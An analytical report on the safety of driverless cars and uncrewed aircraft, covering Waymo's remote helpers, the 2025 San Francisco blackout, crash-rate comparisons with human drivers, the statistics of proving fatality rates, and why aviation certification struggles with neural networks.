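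All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles get help. Waymo said the number of requests per mile had fallen but called the figure a trade secret. Motional said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. That suggests its software has got better at getting round obstacles, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request became more common.

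To measure how much judgement the helpers supply, regulators would need to know the number of requests per mile, how often an answer changed what the vehicle did, and what would have happened without that answer. A company could estimate the effect of the answers by rerunning a sample of requests in simulation without them. If the car nearly always waited a little longer and then continued safely, the helpers are mostly saving time, but if it sometimes drove into wet concrete, they are supplying judgement that the software lacks.

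### A wrong answer in Austin

Human help can also make a car's behaviour worse. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus. It then sent a remote helper the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", according to the NTSB's preliminary report. The helper, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the bus had both stop arms out and children were boarding. The car, which was empty, then passed the bus without hitting anyone.

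The companies had assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites this case as a reason for doubt. The objection is strong. A car whose sensors detect a cyclist can reject a path that would hit the cyclist. When its software is unsure and it sends a question to remote staff, it has much less basis for rejecting their answer.

Markey's office also wonders whether the helper lacked a US driving licence or received outdated information because of a slow connection. A missing licence seems unlikely, since the helpers without US licences are in the Philippines. A typical delay of 150 milliseconds would not explain the error, because the car had already stopped for the bus. Investigators had not determined the cause when the preliminary report came out in March.

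Waymo could make such errors less likely by requiring two helpers to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. Waiting for a second answer would add little delay, since the car has already stopped.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the software sometimes requested confirmation before crossing, a precaution Waymo had introduced early in its deployment, and the car waited for an answer.

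In a filing with California's regulator, Waymo (2026) says that the first signals failed around noon and that its cars coped well for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for help rose far above normal. Helpers took longer to answer, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Waymo at first refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It later disclosed that 829 cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

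That percentage understates the disruption. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

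Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo could have suspended its service sooner, but the power cut led to a shortage of helpers because the software requested confirmation from them.

A small team can serve a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs a helper 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, 30 cars need help at once, with a standard deviation of

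√(3,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 5.4

so 70 helpers would almost always be enough. In a blackout, many cars need help for the same reason at the same time. If just one in ten of the 829 cars had been waiting for an answer at once, there would have been 83 requests. That is more than 70 helpers could handle at once, and they had other cities to cover too. Redundant sensors have the same weakness when a single cause affects all of them.

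Adding helpers might not have cleared the streets quickly either. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Some cars may have to move first, which is hard to arrange if helpers deal with each car separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake might also crack roads, bring down wires and cut the phone network that connects the cars to the helpers. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that regulators should require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say when it would have enough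 staff to respond faster.

### Supervising aircraft from the ground

Many uncrewed aircraft have a remote pilot who can fly them, so people on the ground often have more control over an aircraft than Waymo's helpers have over a car. Under US rules, a person needs a waiver to fly more than one small drone at a time. Delivery companies have obtained permission for one person to oversee several, and Boeing's air-taxi company, Wisk, plans to have one person oversee several aircraft carrying passengers. Moving each pilot from the cockpit to an office would save little on wages, so the commercial benefit depends on each person overseeing several aircraft.

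If one supervisor oversees ten aircraft, and each independently needs full attention 1% of the time, two or more will need it at once about 0.4% of the time. An aircraft with smoke in the cabin can't wait for the supervisor to be free, as a robotaxi usually can at the kerb. A storm could also affect all ten aircraft at once. The emergency on Qantas Flight 32 occupied five pilots for about 50 minutes.

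Communication delay is another problem. Beyond the range of ground radio, remote pilots usually rely on satellites. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 km above the equator, so a signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to travel up and back down. The pilot therefore can't see the effect of a command for at least 0.48 seconds, plus processing time. Partly because of this delay, the US Air Force for many years used a separate crew near the runway to control its Reaper drones by direct radio during takeoff and landing. Satellites in low orbit reduce the delay considerably.

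Remote pilots also make mistakes that a pilot aboard might not. In 2006 a Predator B drone was patrolling the Arizona border when its pilot's console locked up. The pilot switched to another console without first setting its controls to match those on the original. One lever was set to cut off the fuel, so the engine stopped and the drone crashed.

If the link fails completely, the aircraft follows a plan stored on board, such as circling while it tries to reconnect and then returning to base. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link over Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its stored plan, and it flew about 23 miles into restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control.

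Waymo and Aurora say their vehicles can find a safe place to stop if they lose contact with remote staff. An aircraft has to keep flying, and the fault that cut the link, such as an electrical fire, may also have made its stored plan unsafe to follow. An uncrewed airliner would therefore need enough judgement aboard to reach a runway from anywhere on its route, even with a serious fault and no help from the ground.

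## What the safety record shows and what it can prove

A fleet's crash record reflects everything that keeps it safe, including its remote staff. It can measure how often people get hurt, but it can't directly measure how much the software understands. Waymo has by far the longest public record. According to its safety data page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in five metropolitan areas, by the end of June 2026. The counts below are derived from the percentages and differences published on that page.

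| Crashes involving | Expected of average human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

The figures include every crash in which a Waymo car was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault. With only three serious crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, allowing for chance alone.

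The gains vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of the injury crashes Waymo's cars still have.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Every percentage depends on an estimate of what human drivers would have done over the same distance. Waymo makes the estimate as follows:

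1. It takes police crash records and total miles driven from the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, both were in a crash, so counting the collision once would make people look safer than they are.
3. It raises the human rate for injury crashes, because US regulators estimate that 32% of these never reach the police. If the police record 68 crashes, Waymo assumes there were 100.
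4. It adjusts for location. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with 5.2.

Waymo doesn't correct for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. Its cars are also newer than average, but this seems to make little difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models.

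The comparison omits freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones in 2026.

### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, checked the record with a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started from the crash reports that NHTSA requires from operators of automated vehicles. Until June 2025, operators had to report almost any contact, even a scrape that no human driver would report. The researchers therefore read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of 736 crashes from several companies, they judged that 159 were or might be serious enough to report to the police.

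Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those, in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. They rear-ended another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers.

The exception was Austin, where Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives 4%, but both figures are based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could have been anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

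In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. Most of the gap comes from differences between their benchmarks.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | IIHS | IIHS, corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

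After the correction for unreported crashes, the two benchmarks nearly match in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is still more than three times as high as the institute's. The main reason is probably location, because the institute's figure covers Oakland and many suburbs, while Waymo's is weighted towards the dense streets where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's benchmark is therefore more relevant in principle, but the size of the company's advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on the adjustment. The overall result depends on it much less. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 55% lower than even the institute's uncorrected average of 1.49.

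Teoh and colleagues point out another bias. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anybody is aboard, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

Streetsblog USA (2026) considers the human driver far too low a safety standard, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a car "safe", since the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets a higher standard, that of a careful and competent driver. If such drivers had, hypothetically, half as many injury crashes as the average, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 64%, which would still be large. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped, so the record doesn't show how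 they would do elsewhere.

### Other operators

No other company has published enough data to support a similar comparison. NHTSA requires operators to report crashes but not miles driven, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports the institute's complaint that this incomplete reporting makes crash rates hard to compare.

About a year after its launch in Austin, Tesla's robotaxi service had reported 18 crashes, a low number that Electrek attributes to how little the cars drive. By October 2026, they had driven roughly 2 million miles unsupervised. That is too few to show much about serious injuries, because average human drivers on Waymo's streets would have had about 0.4 serious crashes over that distance.

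Baidu's Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles. That would be enough for a good comparison, but China's government publishes no crash data. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* quotes the Berkeley researcher Steven Shladover as saying that censors remove people's posts about such crashes. Apollo Go had one failure too big to hide in early April, when its cars stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

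### How many miles would prove it

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so proving anything about them takes far more driving. If a fleet has fatal crashes at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of getting through n miles without one is e^(−rn). To be confident at level C that the true rate is below r, the fleet has to drive far enough without a death to make that chance no greater than 1 − C:

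n = −ln(1 − C) / r

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND applied this in 2016 to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence,

n = −ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

"Driving to Safety" (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet now covers it in about 16 months. The US rate has hardly changed since 2013, and NHTSA (2026) estimates it at 1.10 for 2025.

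Waymo's 271 million miles come very close, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a law firm's review of the records, lists three up to August 2026:

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A Waymo car was one of several vehicles in a collision. Early reports did not blame it.
- **Tempe, September 2025.** A motorcycle hit the back of a Waymo car that had slowed to turn into a parking lot, and a second vehicle then struck the rider.
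- **Dallas, August 2026.** An SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo car, which by the company's account was down to about 5 mph when it touched him.

Nobody has established that Waymo's software caused any of these deaths. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports a November crash that left one person with life-threatening injuries, so the number of deaths may now be higher.

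The formula above works only for a record with no deaths. *Driving to Safety*, as Kalra and Paddock called their report, was about planning such a test, whereas *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a method for records with up to ten fatal crashes. The standard calculation finds the highest rate that could still plausibly have produced so few. Each death raises the distance needed to show a rate below 1.09:

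| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Two of the three crashes happened before the end of June 2026. From that record, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that Waymo's rate is below about 2.3 per 100 million miles, which is roughly twice the national death rate.

That comparison is unfair to Waymo, though, because it sets deaths per mile on all American roads against the number of cars involved in fatal crashes on city streets. A better comparison uses the institute's data, in which human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June, but they were in two. If their true rate matched the human one, they would be in two or fewer about 6%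 of the time. After the Dallas crash, the equivalent figure is about 10%. The evidence favours Waymo but is not strong enough to rule out chance by the usual standard, and the company itself says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

Excluding crashes that someone else caused would let the zero-death formula apply again, but the human benchmark would have to exclude such crashes too. That would lower the benchmark, so the fleet would have to drive further to show that its death rate was below it.

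All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays constant, which it doesn't if the software changes. A Waymo crash report filed in May 2026 lists the driving software as Version 10 (Platform Aeronaut, *NHTSA SGO crash report*, 2026), and a July report on the same site lists Version 11. If a version stayed in use for two months, the fleet would drive about 34 million miles with it. If there were no deaths in that time, that would show only that the version's death rate was below about 9 per 100 million miles.

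Miles driven by earlier versions should count only in part, because a new version usually keeps most of the old one's behaviour but can also introduce faults, as the update that caused Waymo's school-bus fault did. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by a safety researcher, calls the assumption that nothing changes usually wrong but still useful, because it exposes claims that would be too optimistic even in the best case. The post recommends asking how much the miles add to the confidence that engineers had before release. Waymo takes a similar approach, pooling data from all its versions to measure the effect on road safety, but using a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to decide whether each new version is safe enough.

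### A billion flight hours

Aviation gave up on proof by mileage long ago. For large airliners, American and European regulators require each failure that could destroy the aircraft to be so unlikely that it occurs about once in a billion flight hours at most. The number comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million hours, and about a tenth of those came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed that a design had about 100 possible failures of this kind:

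0.000001 × 0.1 / 100 = 0.000000001 per hour

To demonstrate that rate by flying, at 95% confidence and without a single failure, would take

−ln(0.05) / 0.000000001 ≈ 3 billion hours

One aircraft flying continuously would need about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years, and an important software change could restart the count. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing cannot establish such rates for software within any practical time.

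Regulators therefore examine the design and the process that produced it. Engineers list what could fail and how bad the result would be. For hardware, they can measure how often each part breaks and calculate how often duplicate parts would fail together. Software doesn't wear out, and any mistake is in every copy, so DO-178C, the standard for flight software, assigns no failure rate to a program. It requires more evidence of careful work as the consequences of an error get worse, with 71 objectives at the highest level.

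### Where learned software does not fit

Under DO-178C, developers break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write code directly from them. They trace every piece of code back to a requirement, which helps expose code with no stated purpose. They then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise.

At the highest level, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program raises the panels that reduce lift only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has armed the system. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the wheel condition false, and one with only the arming condition false. If the programmer left out the check on the wheels, the second test would reveal the error because the panels would rise.

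A neural network can pass this kind of check without the result meaning much. Each unit in a typical network computes

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x values are its inputs and the weights w and the constant b come from training. The same few lines of code run whether the network recognises runways or cats, and a handful of images will exercise all of them. What the network does depends on its millions of weights, and nobody can point to those that implement "detect a runway in haze", or find the ones that do something nobody asked for.

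Cummings and Singh give a different reason, that neural networks are nondeterministic. But a frozen network is usually deterministic once engineers switch off the random choice that makes chatbots vary their answers. Rounding is a subtler cause of variation. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A graphics chip that adds numbers in a different order on each run may therefore produce slightly different results. Engineers can keep the order the same, but this slows the computation somewhat.

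Singh's example was an aircraft that might pass the same water tower on the left on one flight and on the right on another. A deterministic program could also do this, because wind and light are never identical on two flights. A hand-written rule to pass on whichever side has more room could do it too, but the rule is easier to certify because an engineer can work out where it switches from left to right.

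Nobody can work this out for every possible input to a network that uses camera images. Even a grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions.

Small networks are a partial exception. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford mathematically checked a set of 45 networks designed to advise drones on avoiding other aircraft. Each had only five main inputs, such as the distance and direction to the other aircraft, and 300 units. The researchers proved some properties over whole ranges of inputs, for instance that a network would never indicate that the way was clear when another aircraft was close and straight ahead. Certification needs this kind of guarantee, but to prove it someone must be able to define the danger in terms of the inputs, and nobody can specify which combinations of pixels show a fire engine on a runway.

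### Standards and rules in late 2026

Aviation is extending its established assurance methods to the data and training used to build machine learning models. In 2019 SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, began joint work on a standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. They chose to start with models that are trained before they enter service and do not change afterward. EASA's guidance takes a similar approach, called learning assurance. The developer has to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the training data cover them, test the model on separate data and monitor whether it stays within those conditions.

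This makes certification possible for modest tasks, but testing on data falls far short of the aviation target. If a runway detector gets three million independent test images right, we can be 95% confident that it errs less than once in a million images. A camera taking ten images a second produces a million in about 28 hours, so a detector within that limit could still make nearly one error every 28 hours. A designer would have to add other protection, such as a runtime monitor or a second system that works differently, before the aircraft could depend on the detector.

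Regulators remain cautious. EASA's guidance still excludes learned components from the most critical functions. In 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap that favours starting with lower-risk uses and treats models that have finished learning separately from those that continue to learn. The agency does not yet have a general counterpart to DO-178C for neural networks that could take sole charge of an airliner.

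Cars face less scrutiny before release, especially in the United States. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which cover brakes and airbags but not how well the software drives. States such as California also require permits, and NHTSA investigates and seeks recalls after something goes wrong. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that US regulators are pushing for new safety rules on autonomous cars.

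The European Union requires approval before fully automated vehicles can go on the road. Under its 2022 regulation, authorities audit the manufacturer's safety process and test the vehicle. As adopted, the regulation allowed only 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The regulation's suggested target is no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 20 mph, that is 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and demonstrating it would take 600 million miles without a death, more than twice Waymo's total. Europe therefore has to rely mainly on evidence about design and process for cars too.

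### Present, or seldom needed

Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars couldn't handle the challenging situations people meet. This is partly right. If one mile in 3,000 contains a rare scene, as in the company's own logs, its cars have been through about 90,000 such scenes. They have had 183 injury crashes in total, so they caused injuries in at most about 0.2% of those scenes.

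The cars didn't cause most of those crashes either. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind, and in 24 more, another road user hit the Waymo car in some other way. The review found only a few in which the Waymo car may have made a mistake.

But a system can have a low average crash rate without good judgement in strange situations, because ordinary errors cause most crashes. A computer never drives drunk, looks at a phone or gets tired, and avoiding those faults takes none of the four capacities. If 5% of human injury crashes came from situations that call for judgement (an invented figure), a system could handle those situations badly and still have a low average crash rate.

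| Injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Hypothetical robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations | 3.58 | 0.29 (92% fewer) |
| Strange situations | 0.19 | 0.38 (twice as many) |
| **Total** | **3.77** | **0.67 (82% fewer)** |

The total equals Waymo's actual rate, so a car could match Waymo's overall record while being twice as dangerous as people in the situations that critics worry about. Nothing shows that Waymo's cars are like this, but the average can't rule it out. Passengers have good reason to prefer even the hypothetical car, since they are less likely to be hurt in it.

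Individual errors are more revealing. In October 2025, a routing mistake sent a Waymo car that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. After a little over two minutes, an SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo car, which braked hard but rolled onto his foot. The car stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency services lifted it off. Staying still after hitting someone is the right rule for a case like the Cruise crash, but a human driver who heard the teenager shouting would have known to move.

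In both cases the car did what is usually safest but lacked the common sense to recognize an exception. Crash statistics also leave out failures that happen to hurt nobody, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

A car with these gaps can still have an excellent safety record because stopping is safe often enough on the road. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent, so Waymo's miles are very weak evidence about flight. A record of emergencies that software handled without a crew would be more useful. Autoland's single emergency landing adds little to that record, since two conscious pilots were watching.
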